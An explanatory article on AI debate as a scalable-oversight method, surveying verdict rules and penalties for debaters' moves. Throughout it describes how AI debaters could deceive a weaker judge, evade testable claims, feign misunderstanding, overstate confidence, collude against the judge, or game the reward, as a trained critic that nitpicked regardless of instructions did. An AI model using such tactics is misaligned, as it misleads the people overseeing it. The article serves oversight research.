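# Which moves a judge should penalise in AI debate

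## How an AI debate is judged and what a penalty is

AI debate is a method for supervising an AI system on questions that the supervisor cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue over an answer, and a less capable judge, either a human or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which system won. Developers can use the verdict as a training reward or to decide whether to accept an answer or allow an action. The method is part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems with more knowledge than the people checking them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while at OpenAI.

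The judge often sees little beyond what the debaters choose to write. A debater can state a falsehood, sidestep a question, invent a quotation or hide a faulty step in a long proof, and a judge who lets such moves pass will reward them. A judge who penalises freely, however, will sometimes punish debaters who are right but argue clumsily.

### The 2018 proposal

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, then the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge follows a verdict rule, which is an instruction in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues gave this example: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

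"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate leaves out other considerations, such as the beaches and the weather in February. The full case for either destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for a judge to read, but if both debaters are strong and each picks its best reply, one path through the tree is evidence about the rest. Similarly, an amateur can see who won a game of Go between two professionals without being able to assess their moves.

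In the proposal, changing one's answer is already a losing move, meaning that it forfeits the debate whatever else the debater wrote. If Alice answers Alaska, her opponent replies Bali, and she then switches to Hawaii, she loses because Bali was a sufficient reply to her original answer. The rule looks harsh because people who want to learn from each other often change their minds. Irving and colleagues defend it by arguing that fully trained agents should be using their best arguments from the start.

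An example from arithmetic shows why a lie might be hard to defend. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob makes her split the total, and she says there are 16 up to 50 and 10 above. One of these figures must be false, and Bob challenges the first. She splits that range again, and after a few more rounds she has to claim that 49 is prime. The judge can reject this by knowing that 7 × 7 is 49, without counting any primes.

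Irving and colleagues describe debate using complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The judge's check is a fast computation, H. Alice wins a two-step debate on question q if there is a statement x such that H(q, x, y) favours her for every reply y. A judge who checks a lone answer can handle problems in the class NP, whose solutions have short proofs. With enough alternating steps and perfect play, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation runs. PSPACE is widely believed to be much larger than NP. They offer this only as an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. For real judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as a question for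 experiment.

The scoring is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and Bob always gains by exposing a flaw in Alice's case. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both seemed honest, but advised against it because nobody can define honesty in advance and the two agents could settle on lies that fit together. Debaters are trained by self-play, in which one model argues both sides over many debates and each verdict shifts it towards whatever won. The hope is that training ends near an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone, and that these strategies are honest. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), this requires that no debater can earn more reward by giving a dishonest answer. The paper adds that this must hold for debaters with realistic computing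 limits, since training cannot otherwise be expected to reach the equilibrium.

### Consultancy, or debate without an opponent

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) introduced this baseline. Judges in the study answered questions about science fiction stories they could not read, while the human experts arguing before them had the full text and could reveal short verified quotations. In the consultancies, a coin flip decided whether the expert would defend the right or the wrong answer. Judges were correct 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.

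Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce what human raters prefer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary chatbot use has the same structure, since one model argues and one person decides whether to accept what it says.

The ten-point gap probably overstates debate's advantage over consultancy. A consultancy judge hears only one side, and half the time it is the wrong one, which is why *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) calls consultancy a weak baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) objects in particular to making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse. The 2024 study also tried "open" versions, in which the AI picks its own side, and found that judges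 accepted the AI's choice less often in debate than in consultancy.

Michael and colleagues attributed 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies to experts who obscured the relevant evidence. A rule against doing so would have been hard to enforce, because the judge could not see the missing evidence and nobody else was there to point it out. Most of the penalties proposed for debate depend on an opponent who knows enough to spot the defect and gains by reporting it.

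### Why the verdict rule matters

Training teaches debaters to do whatever the verdict rule rewards, even when they are instructed to do something else. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google DeepMind model to play both a solver of mathematics problems and a critic of the solutions. A weaker model voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remainder. After training, the critic nitpicked whether its instructions were to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest case against them.

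The wording of the judge's instructions matters a lot. Irving and colleagues expected no real system to reach perfect play, and thought that behaviour close to the equilibrium would depend critically on how much the judge values a better argument relative to having flaws pointed out. Rival verdict rules weigh these two differently.

The proposal by Irving and colleagues leans towards penalising flaws. In competitive debating, a team loses ground by leaving any of its opponents' arguments unanswered, but here a debater need only refute one. Without this rule, a debate could not follow a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues foresaw that human judges would find this unnatural. If Bob makes a moving point and a weaker one, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still side with Bob. For cases built from many pieces of weak evidence, they would let debaters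 state their confidence in each piece, and an opponent could attack only overconfidence.

### Wrong answers, bad arguments, misconduct and failure to persuade

A judge penalising bad moves must distinguish several things that are easily confused. An example is the question of whether 91 is prime, which it is not, since 7 × 13 = 91.

A judge cannot penalise a debater just for giving a wrong answer, such as saying that 91 is prime, because the purpose of the debate is to find out which answer is wrong. Any penalty has to be for something visible in the transcript. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an agent for admitting that a question is too hard, provided that it can defend that claim against an opponent who disputes it.

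Suppose a debater says that 91 is not prime because it ends in 1. The answer is right but the argument is bad, since 11 and 31 also end in 1 and are prime. Whether the debater should win depends on the verdict rule. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to rule on the final answer and ignore the quality of the reasoning, so a debater can win with a broken proof. They note a drawback of this rule. A judge who spots the broken step can no longer rely on that debater's answer and may have to work out the problem alone, which is much harder than confirming an error. Under the 2018 rule, the opponent needs only to expose the bad step, so the debater with the right answer may lose.

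A breach of conduct is a violation of the debate's rules, whether or not the debater's claim is true. For example, a debater might insert a line that pretends to come from the judge and says the matter is settled.

A debater might argue that 91 is not prime because 2 to the power 90 leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, and by Fermat's little theorem the remainder would be 1 if 91 were prime. The argument is sound and decisive, but a judge who doesn't know the theorem may not be persuaded. An argument that only fails to persuade has no flaw that a rule could identify. Sometimes the judge is at fault. In 33% of the mistaken debate verdicts that Michael and colleagues examined, the judge had ended the debate too early for the debaters to answer the judge's final reasoning. In 46%, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, and a judge who treated a weak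 case as a sign of dishonesty would have made those errors worse.

A penalty is a loss that a rule imposes on a debater for a defect, meaning a feature of a move that the rule names in advance. It is separate from what a debater ordinarily loses by failing to persuade the judge. Michael and colleagues, for example, scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to that debater's answer, so a debater lost one point if that probability fell from 80% to 40%.

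### Forms a penalty can take

The most severe penalty is automatic loss, as when Alice switches to Hawaii. Irving and colleagues also suggested telling judges to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. The drawback is that the verdict then reflects who misbehaved rather than which answer is better. Buhl and colleagues point out that in the standard form of the game, a debater also loses by failing to find a flaw in the opponent's argument. This puts honest debaters at risk whenever a flaw exists but is too hard to find.

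Deducting points is a milder penalty than declaring the debate lost. It also reduces the incentive to gamble that all-or-nothing verdicts give a debater who is behind. Such a debater might lie, much as a Go player who is behind starts a big fight. Irving and colleagues proposed that the judge give one side any score between −1 and 1 and the other side the negative of that score, so a gamble that worsens a debater's position on average also lowers its expected score.

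Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people at OpenAI, described a cleverer penalty in a 2021 interview with Filan, host of the AXRP podcast. It applies when each debater says the other has made a mistake and the judge cannot tell which accusation to pursue. Either debater may choose, but loses a small part of its score for doing so. An honest debater can choose several times, follow the dispute to an obvious error, win, and recover the lost points. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument loses points and finds no error. Without the penalty, the dishonest debater could steer every dispute into some pointless question and force a draw.

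A program can apply penalties for length and format because they require no judgement about content. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques and rebuttals to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. They concede that the limits also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Output in an invalid format received −1 instead of the usual reward, which is worse than losing every vote. Michael and colleagues capped the length of each turn but penalised only the judge for extra rounds, at 0.05 points a round. They reasoned that penalising debaters for extra rounds would give a debater who expected to lose a motive to lose faster.

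Removal takes the offending move out before the judge reads it. In conversation, Barnes suggested having monitors watch for anything suspicious and banning certain styles of argument, such as political appeals or harmful rhetoric, but these ideas had not been tested. Removal can help because a judge who has read an emotional appeal may not be able to disregard it, however many points the debater loses. However, a monitor may delete a sound argument without the judge knowing.

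### The test for a penalty

A penalty helps only if the dishonest debater incurs it more often than the honest one. The honest debater defends the better answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends the worse answer using whatever tactics might win. In the original game, neither agent has to take the dishonest role, and both may give the same answer. But experimenters usually assign the roles so that they can compare them.

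A penalty rule is useful only if it penalises dishonest debaters more than honest ones, and a rule can detect real defects without doing that. A rule against overlong speeches could identify every one correctly and still do no good if honest debaters ran over as often as dishonest ones. If honest debaters ran over more often, because a true explanation took more room than a confident denial, the rule would train models away from the truth. A penalty for a sound move, or against the debater with the right answer, is a wrongful penalty. Some wrongful penalties are tolerable as long as dishonest debaters are penalised more.

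The closest published measure is the "agent score difference" of Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*. It is the reward an agent gets for arguing the true answer minus the reward it gets for arguing the false one. They prefer it to counting how often the judge is right, because current models mostly choose to defend correct answers, so a judge who believed everything would look accurate while providing no oversight. Like any test of a penalty, the measure requires someone to know the true answer and relies on dishonesty from models told to argue the false side, which may not resemble a model that has learned to deceive.

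Irving and colleagues' first experiment included an early example of a rule that hurt the liar without hurting the honest side. Two search programs saw a handwritten digit and revealed a few of its pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the honest side won 74.4% of games when the liar could win through any wrong guess by the judge, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to a digit beforehand. With four pixels, the figures were 59.7% and 85.2%. The programs could not lie about the pixels, so the result is only weak evidence about debates in words. The rule did not restrict the honest side, which only ever had one digit to defend. The liar never broke the rule either, but lost because it could no longer switch digits. Counting penalties can therefore understate a rule's effect, and a comparison of the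 two sides has to include the moves each gives up to avoid a penalty.

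## False statements and the rules that make them lose

A false statement is a lie only if the debater believes it is false, as *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out. A debater who believed the wrong answer could argue for it as effectively as its opponent argued for the right one. Judges usually see only the transcript and cannot tell what a debater believes, so a verdict rule has to treat lies and honest mistakes alike.

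A penalty deters lying only if the judge can apply it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) reasons that a lie is a bad move when the opponent can point it out and the judge can then test and penalise it. In the paper's mathematical model, the judge can test one fact per debate. Real judges can often test more, but they still leave most claims unchecked, and verdict rules differ mainly in how they treat those claims.

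### Adding up a long list

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, compared verdict rules using a simple problem. The debaters have to add up a list of numbers, and the judge can add only two numbers at a time. Suppose the list is 12, 9, 14, 15, 8, 11, 13 and 9. Bob correctly says it adds up to 91, and Alice says 92. Checking the whole list takes seven additions, but the judge has time for only three.

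The judge can still catch Alice if she has to split the sum, as she had to split the count of primes. She says the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 42, and the judge confirms that 50 and 42 make 92. Bob challenges the 42. Alice splits it into 19 for the first pair and 23 for the second, and the judge confirms that these make 42. Bob challenges the 23, and the judge adds 13 and 9 and gets 22 instead of 23. With a list of 1,024 numbers, the judge would do ten additions instead of 1,023.

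The debaters could instead reveal the numbers one at a time, but this would be slow. Kovařík and Carey analyse a question of this kind, equivalent to asking whether the total is odd. If odd and even numbers are equally likely, a judge who has seen seven of the eight numbers still has no idea of the answer. Statements about half the list save time, but the judge has to rely on them before anyone checks them. A good verdict rule must therefore encourage debaters to make such statements and make false ones lose.

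### Choosing the likelier answer

Under the simplest rule, the judge chooses whichever answer seems more likely to be true. Demski objected that this rule gives debaters little reason to split the sum. Early in training, debaters make many mistakes, so the judge has no reason to take Bob's word that the last four numbers add up to 41. If the judge still distrusts the debaters after they have improved, the transcript can't establish the total, because it contains only unproven half-sums and a few additions.

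A trusting judge causes a different problem. In Demski's version of the game, Alice answers first and Bob must choose a different answer. A well-trained Alice will usually choose the right answer, and the judge will learn to expect this. The judge will then discount Bob's objections, and may treat even a proven error as a slip that leaves Alice's total intact, so Alice risks little by starting to lie. Demski acknowledged that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he wanted to see an argument for it.

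Under this rule, the judge treats a false statement only as evidence about the answer. If both debaters are bad at arithmetic, proving that Alice added two numbers wrongly is only weak evidence that Bob's total is right.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, defended the rule. She suggested training the debaters on human debates first, so that the judge would have competent arguments to reward from the start. She also had in mind yes-or-no questions on which each debater has a fixed side, so that the judge can't infer who is right from the speaking order. Demski agreed that fixed sides greatly reduced his objections. For open-ended questions, he suggested hiding from the judge which debater answered first.

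### Letting unanswered claims stand

Judges of competitive debates often accept a claim unless the opponent refutes it, and accept the refutation unless someone refutes that in turn. Under this rule, the judge accepts Bob's half-sums unless Alice refutes them. Demski rejected the rule because it rewards whoever speaks last. Alice could wait until her final turn and claim that the first four numbers add up to 51. Checking this takes three additions, so if the judge has already used one, it has too few left to check the claim and must accept it.

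Kovařík and Carey calculated how much a debater can gain by having the last word. In their model, each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, and the judge ends the debate with a belief on the same scale. A debater's score is the opponent's distance from that belief minus the debater's own distance. If the answers are 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, the debater who said 0.9 scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. When both answers are optimal and both debaters argue perfectly, the second to argue expects to gain the whole distance between the answers. Based on this result, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order of argument as a check. If the scores change significantly, the debate is probably far from finding the truth.

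Demski's remedy was to end debates at random, with the same chance of stopping after every turn. Debaters then don't know which turn will be the last, and every claim faces the same expected scrutiny. A lie still succeeds if the debate stops right after it.

### Losing on the first recognised falsehood

Demski also considered a stricter rule, suggested by the losing move in the 2018 proposal. Under this rule, the first debater to say something the judge recognises as false loses. If neither does, the judge chooses the more likely answer. The opponent can help the judge recognise a falsehood, but only with arguments the judge can check.

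At first he thought this rule would work, because debaters would learn to stay honest for longer and longer. He then noticed that the rule makes it safe to say little. If Alice says only that the total is 92, she has made one claim, which the judge has no time to check. If Bob says that the total is 91 and that the two halves add up to 50 and 41, he has made three claims, and a mistake in any of them could lose him the debate. The judge can confirm that 50 and 41 make 91, but Bob could have picked any two numbers that add up to 91. Since the judge has recognised no falsehood, the judge has to choose the answer that seems likelier, which is Alice's if debaters who answer first are usually right.

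Bob cannot force Alice to explain herself, because the rule penalises false statements and she has refused to make any statement the judge could test. The rule therefore puts more risk on the debater who gives reasons, who in this case is the honest one.

### Treating unchallenged claims as defensible

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied with a rule for how the judge should treat unchallenged claims. Every debate has a fixed number of rounds. When none remain, the judge makes a best guess from what the debaters have said. When N + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges anything, the judge assumes that each could have defended all their statements in a further debate of N rounds. If a debater does challenge a claim, the two debaters argue only about that claim for N rounds, and the judge decides the whole debate on the result.

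Bob now benefits from splitting the sum. If Alice challenges his 50 or his 41, the additions will show he was right. If she challenges neither, the judge assumes he could have defended both. Alice can no longer win by refusing to explain her total, because Christiano's rule favours a debater who gives an unchallenged justification over one who gives none.

How much a judge can infer from an opponent's silence depends on how many rounds remain. Exposing a false total for eight numbers takes two splits, which leave the judge a pair to add. If a strong opponent doesn't challenge the total with at least two rounds left, that is good evidence that it is correct, but with none left it is no evidence. Demski worried that debaters would save their indefensible claims for the end. Christiano answered that a judge should by then accept only what seems true without further argument, so a debater who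 makes a modest claim will do better than one who makes a sweeping one.

Christiano acknowledged that the judge's assumption is false early in training, when debaters miss errors they could have challenged. Even after training, the lack of a challenge shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from making one. He said the open research question is basically how much a judge can conclude from this.

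### Assuming that one debater is honest

In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the rules that OpenAI was using at the end of 2019 for debates between people about physics puzzles. In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four short claims, then objects to parts of the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of the final round wins the debate.

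The judge assumes that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A debater therefore loses if there is compelling evidence that they have lied or misled, and the judge can accept any claim on which both debaters agree. The judge needs to find only one lie, which Barnes and colleagues consider much easier than weighing the overall strength of two arguments. In the list game, the final addition shows that Alice's 23 is false, so Bob wins even though nobody has proved that the total is 91.

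The assumption will sometimes be wrong, since both debaters may be lying. Barnes and colleagues argue that this does not change which strategy is best. Suppose that, under this rule, an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. If both debaters have the same options, each can guarantee an even chance of winning by playing perfectly. A dishonest strategy wins less than half the time against an honest opponent, so it cannot guarantee an even chance. Perfect play must therefore be honest, whatever the judge does when both debaters lie.

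This argument is about the end of training, and Barnes and colleagues say they had not fully resolved how the assumption would affect training itself. Early on, both debaters may well be wrong. If Alice says 92 and Bob says 95, Bob can win by exposing Alice's error even though his own total is further from the truth. He has at least practised finding errors. The rule about agreement is riskier, because two copies of one model may make the same mistake. If both wrongly think that the first four numbers add up to 51, neither will object and the judge will accept it as true.

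### When the right side gets a detail wrong

The rules also differ in how they treat an honest debater who makes a mistake. Suppose Bob correctly splits 91 into 50 and 41, but then says that the last two pairs make 18 and 23, when they make 19 and 22. Alice, who still says 92, points to the last pair, and the judge adds 13 and 9 and gets 22 instead of 23.

A judge who is choosing the likelier answer learns that Bob's explanation contains an error, but has no new reason to believe Alice's total. If unanswered claims stand, Bob can correct the error as long as he has another turn. If the first recognised falsehood loses, Bob loses, because the judge has not recognised that Alice's total is also false. Under the 2019 rules, Bob also loses if he insists on the 23, because the dispute about that pair decides the whole debate. Alice would therefore have a strong incentive to steer the debate there.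 Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which challenged objection to pursue, to make the test hard.

Bob can avoid this loss by accepting the objection. Under the 2019 rules, an objection becomes part of a debater's argument once the debater accepts it. Bob can agree that the last pair makes 22, correct the other pair to 19, and still have 41. Alice cannot do the same when Bob challenges her 23. If she accepts that the last pair makes 22, her last four numbers make 41 rather than 42, and her total falls to 91. She could make up the difference by changing another number, but that number would then be false. In this example, only the honest debater can accept a correction and keep his total, so a penalty for refusing a sound correction would separate the two sides better than a penalty for the original mistake.

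Christiano described a later version of the rules in which the debaters settle a narrower question, then return to the original one and can make new arguments. A debater who has made an untenable claim eventually receives a penalty for it, in addition to the result of the narrower debate. The debater could lose some points for the mistake without losing the whole debate.

Rules that make a debater lose for any false statement are hardest on long explanations. If a careful debater gets each statement right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, an explanation with 20 statements has about a 33% chance of containing at least one error. A dishonest debater must also say something false, but if the rules allow debaters to stay silent, that falsehood may be a single claim that the judge cannot check.

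### Changing one's answer

The 2018 proposal does not let a debater correct the answer itself, so Alice loses when she switches from Alaska to Hawaii. If she could switch, Bob would need a reply to every destination she might name next, instead of one good reply to Alaska. A dishonest debater could also abandon each answer as soon as the opponent refuted it.

The rule also discourages debaters from admitting they were wrong. Suppose Alice sincerely preferred Alaska when the debate began, but Bob's reply has made her realise that Hawaii is better than both Alaska and Bali. If she says so, she loses for certain. If she has even a 10% chance of winning by defending Alaska, she does better by hiding what she has learned. The 2018 game also lets debaters resign when they do not expect another statement to change the judge's mind, but a debater who resigns still loses.

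Irving and colleagues' defence of the rule applies only to fully trained agents. Earlier in training, a debater may change its answer because it has learned something from the opponent, and penalising the change teaches it to keep quiet. The 2019 rules reduce the problem by letting debaters correct supporting claims, but a debater who realises its whole answer is wrong still gains nothing by admitting it.

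### Scoring each turn separately

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, by Demski, proposes a scoring rule meant to make honest concession worthwhile. The judge assesses each turn as it happens, assuming that nobody will refute it later. A debater gets 1 point for a rebuttal that seems decisive, and the opponent loses 2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0.

In his example, someone finds $100 and asks how to spend it. The first system suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gains 1 point and the first loses 2. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, so the first system gains 1 point and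 the second loses 2. The second system then concedes, which loses it no points, and both finish on −1.

Points add up over the debate, so an earlier lie does not change what a debater can gain or lose on the next turn. Because each further lie risks another 2 points, a debater who is behind has no special reason to gamble, though it would have one under a single final verdict.

Whether lying pays depends on how likely the debate is to stop before the opponent can answer. Suppose that a false rebuttal always convinces the judge at first, and that the opponent always refutes it on the next turn unless the debate has stopped. Let p be the probability that it stops. The liar gains 1 point immediately and loses 2 points with probability 1 − p, so the expected gain is:

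1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

A lie's average score is negative when p is below one half, so conceding, which scores 0, is the better choice. If p is 0.2, a lie loses 0.6 points on average.

If the penalty were 1 point instead of 2, the expected gain from a lie would be 1 − (1 − p) = p. A debater would then gain on average by lying whenever there was any chance of the debate stopping before the penalty applied. At p = 0.2, the average gain would be 0.2 points. The smaller penalty would also make each exchange zero-sum, so Demski needed a penalty larger than the opponent's reward.

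The larger penalty works only if lies are more likely than not to be exposed. If p is 0.2 but the opponent finds the refutation only 60% of the time, the liar is penalised in 48% of cases and gains 0.04 points on average.

The same penalty can hurt honest debaters. Suppose an honest rebuttal convinces the judge, but the opponent has probability r of overturning it with a false reply. The honest debater expects to gain 1 − 2r, so it does better to concede than to expose a lie when r is above one half. With a penalty of 1 point, the expected gain would be 1 − r, which is never negative. A penalty large enough to discourage lies can therefore also discourage honest objections.

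### The case for zero-sum scoring

Vojtěch Kovařík argued that debate needs fully adversarial rewards. In an example that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes, a debater notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in the opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carries a 10% risk of confusing the judge.

Suppose a debater with an even chance of winning notices a flaw. Pointing it out has a 10% chance of confusing the judge, and otherwise raises the debater's chance of winning to 55%. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. If a confused judge declares a draw worth 0, pointing out the flaw gains 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09 points on average. If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, the average is 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so the debater would do better to keep quiet about a real flaw.

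Kovařík and Carey also share the 2018 proposal's concern about rewarding both debaters when both answers seem good. They warn that doing so could lead to an "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me" arrangement.

Demski agreed that penalising both sides for an unclear debate would discourage honest objections. He also admitted that Kovařík's wider worry about cooperation applied to his own scheme. If debaters can always find a rebuttal that convinces the judge, sound or not, each can gain 1 point by making the other lose 2. Debaters who expect this will resign as early as possible. Honest debaters would resign early too, since they have nothing to object to in an honest answer. Developers therefore could not tell from short debates whether training had succeeded, and the debaters would get little practice refuting lies.

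He saw one possible advantage in letting both debaters score well. If developers had a tool that could detect lying inside a model, they could penalise every lie it found. In zero-sum debate, he argued, the second debater usually has to lie because the first has already taken the best answer, so this penalty might stop training from making progress. The advantage disappears if the rules require the debaters to give different answers, and it matters less in the 2018 version, where both can give the same answer.

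The researcher Rohin Shah raised a more serious objection to Demski's scoring. Alice could open with a lie, and Bob might concede at once because he expects Alice to answer any honest rebuttal with another convincing lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad". Shah also argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a rebuttal that convinces the judge, no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions can make honesty the only equilibrium. The debaters could not tell from their scores which arguments were honest.

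Demski later added a note conceding that he had given little argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring. If a dishonest debater can always continue the argument, the judge has a bigger problem than the choice of payoffs. He kept a weaker hope that honest rebuttals are easier to find than dishonest ones, so training might reach an honest equilibrium even though dishonest equilibria exist.

Other researchers have looked for rules under which honest play does not depend on what the opponent does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees for a dominant-strategy equilibrium, in which each debater's strategy is the best available whatever the other does. The guarantees cover only sufficiently stable problems, roughly those where small errors in judging individual steps do not change the answer.

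### Overstated certainty

Exaggerations are partly true. For example, a debater may say that a claim is 99.99% certain when the evidence supports only 98%. A judge who declares one winner will usually reward this, because the claim will turn out to be true 98% of the time, and the debater who said 99.99% will then have been closer than one who said 98%. A model trained to win as often as possible will therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

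A proper scoring rule removes this incentive because debaters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the debater gave to what turned out to be true. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Stated certainty | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | Average when the true chance is 98% |
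|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The exaggerating debater scores slightly better in 98 cases out of 100 but much worse in the other two, so on average it does worse by about 0.086 points. For this reason, the OpenAI team later adopted a proper scoring rule and had debaters maximise their expected score instead of their number of wins. The scoring rule also lets honest debaters admit doubt. If the first falsehood loses the debate, a debater who sincerely asserts something that is 98% likely will sometimes lose. Under a proper scoring rule, it can state the 98% and lose points only for its uncertainty.

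The score depends on someone finding out whether the claim was true. In a debate, the judge will often decide this, and if the judge wrongly rejects a true claim, the debater who was rightly most confident in it receives the largest penalty. The logarithmic score also has no lower limit, so a debater who claims 100% certainty and is wrong receives an infinite penalty. Developers would have to cap either the stated probabilities or the losses.

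### Debates in which nobody lies

The wrong side can win without making a false statement. In the debates that Kovařík and Carey analyse, the debaters only ever reveal true facts, up to N each, and the judge updates correctly on everything revealed. If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can reveal all of them and the debate ends with the correct answer. But if it depends on N + 1 facts, the debate can end with an answer that is as wrong as possible.

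Suppose the question is whether all eight numbers in the list are below 16, and they are. Before the debate, the judge thinks each number is equally likely to be below 16 or not. Bob correctly says yes, but has time to reveal only five numbers. Alice says no and talks about something else. With three numbers hidden, the judge gives Bob's answer a probability of 1 in 8. Bob needed to show every number to convince the judge, so Alice only had to avoid revealing the other three.

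Kovařík and Carey also describe true facts that look damaging until the opponent uses a turn to explain them. A debater can use up the available time by raising one after another. Their results are better when each fact is independent evidence about the answer. The order of speaking then doesn't matter, and the debaters have only one optimal answer. That answer can still be wrong if one side has more evidence left over than the other when time runs out.

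In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and colleagues similarly found that dishonest human debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The 2019 rules therefore allow debaters to object to the structure of an argument as well as to particular claims. Such an objection is harder to settle than a dispute over arithmetic, because the judge has to decide whether several true statements support the conclusion.

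*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes the same point about oversight in general. A protocol can produce the right verdict and keep each report locally accurate without controlling what else the transcript leads the judge to believe. The paper cites Hu et al. (2026) on how language models can use evidence to manipulate beliefs without relying on directly false claims.

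## Evasion, stalling and shifting meaning

Debaters can also protect a wrong answer by never making a claim definite enough to test. Suppose Bob asks Alice whether melting ice raises the water level in a full glass. Alice fails to answer if she talks about something else. She feigns misunderstanding if she knows what Bob means but asks him to explain it. She stalls by repetition if she keeps asking a question he has already answered. She equivocates if she uses a term in one sense to defend a claim and in another to draw her conclusion from it. Equivocation is the basis of the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, says they only meant a modest one.

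Honest debaters also do things that look like evasion or stalling. Bob may refuse to say yes or no because the question rests on a false assumption, or repeat a question because Alice ignored it. Feigned misunderstanding is the hardest of the evasive moves to prove, because it depends on what Alice understood. It leaves less evidence than a straw man, which *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) defines as restating the opponent's position in a weaker or more extreme form and attacking that version. A judge can compare a straw man with the original claim, but if Alice pretends not to understand and asks for clarification, she may not misstate anything.

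Some rules try to forbid these moves directly. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tells debaters that unanswered arguments count as conceded and warns them that shifting or contradicting their own arguments damages their credibility. The warning helps only if the judge notices the shift. The concession rule also gives debaters a reason to raise more points than their opponents can answer. In American policy debate, a competitive format for students, speakers read at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible, according to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a 2026 post by a former competitor.

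### The physics debates at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues studied these tactics in debates between people, who stood in for highly capable AI systems. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong but debaters could answer with confidence. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed the right answer but nobody on the team could explain it. If asked for a reason, an honest debater could only have pointed to the video, and a judge might have mistaken that for evasion.

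At first, debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the team planned to have many online workers judge the transcripts. The workers tended to rush. The team then tried better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

The team therefore aimed for rules that would let judges identify the right answer more than 90% of the time, taking no more than ten minutes to read the debate and decide. Meeting this target would show that honesty had a clear advantage, and the team could check it faster than it could compare small differences in accuracy. Barnes later told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work, in which the team watched people exploit a set of rules and then changed the rules. The work produced detailed examples of evasion but did not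 measure how often each side evaded.

Dishonest debaters avoided scrutiny by ignoring questions and requests to focus on one part of their argument, and judges lost track of which objections they had answered. They also pretended not to understand, or complained that a question was too vague. Often both sides just repeated slightly different versions of their most persuasive point.

In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked a new question of its own. Barnes and colleagues say this debater was pretending not to understand, to gain time and take control of the debate. But an honest debater could have asked for the same clarification, so a penalty based on the wording alone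 would have applied to honest and dishonest debaters alike.

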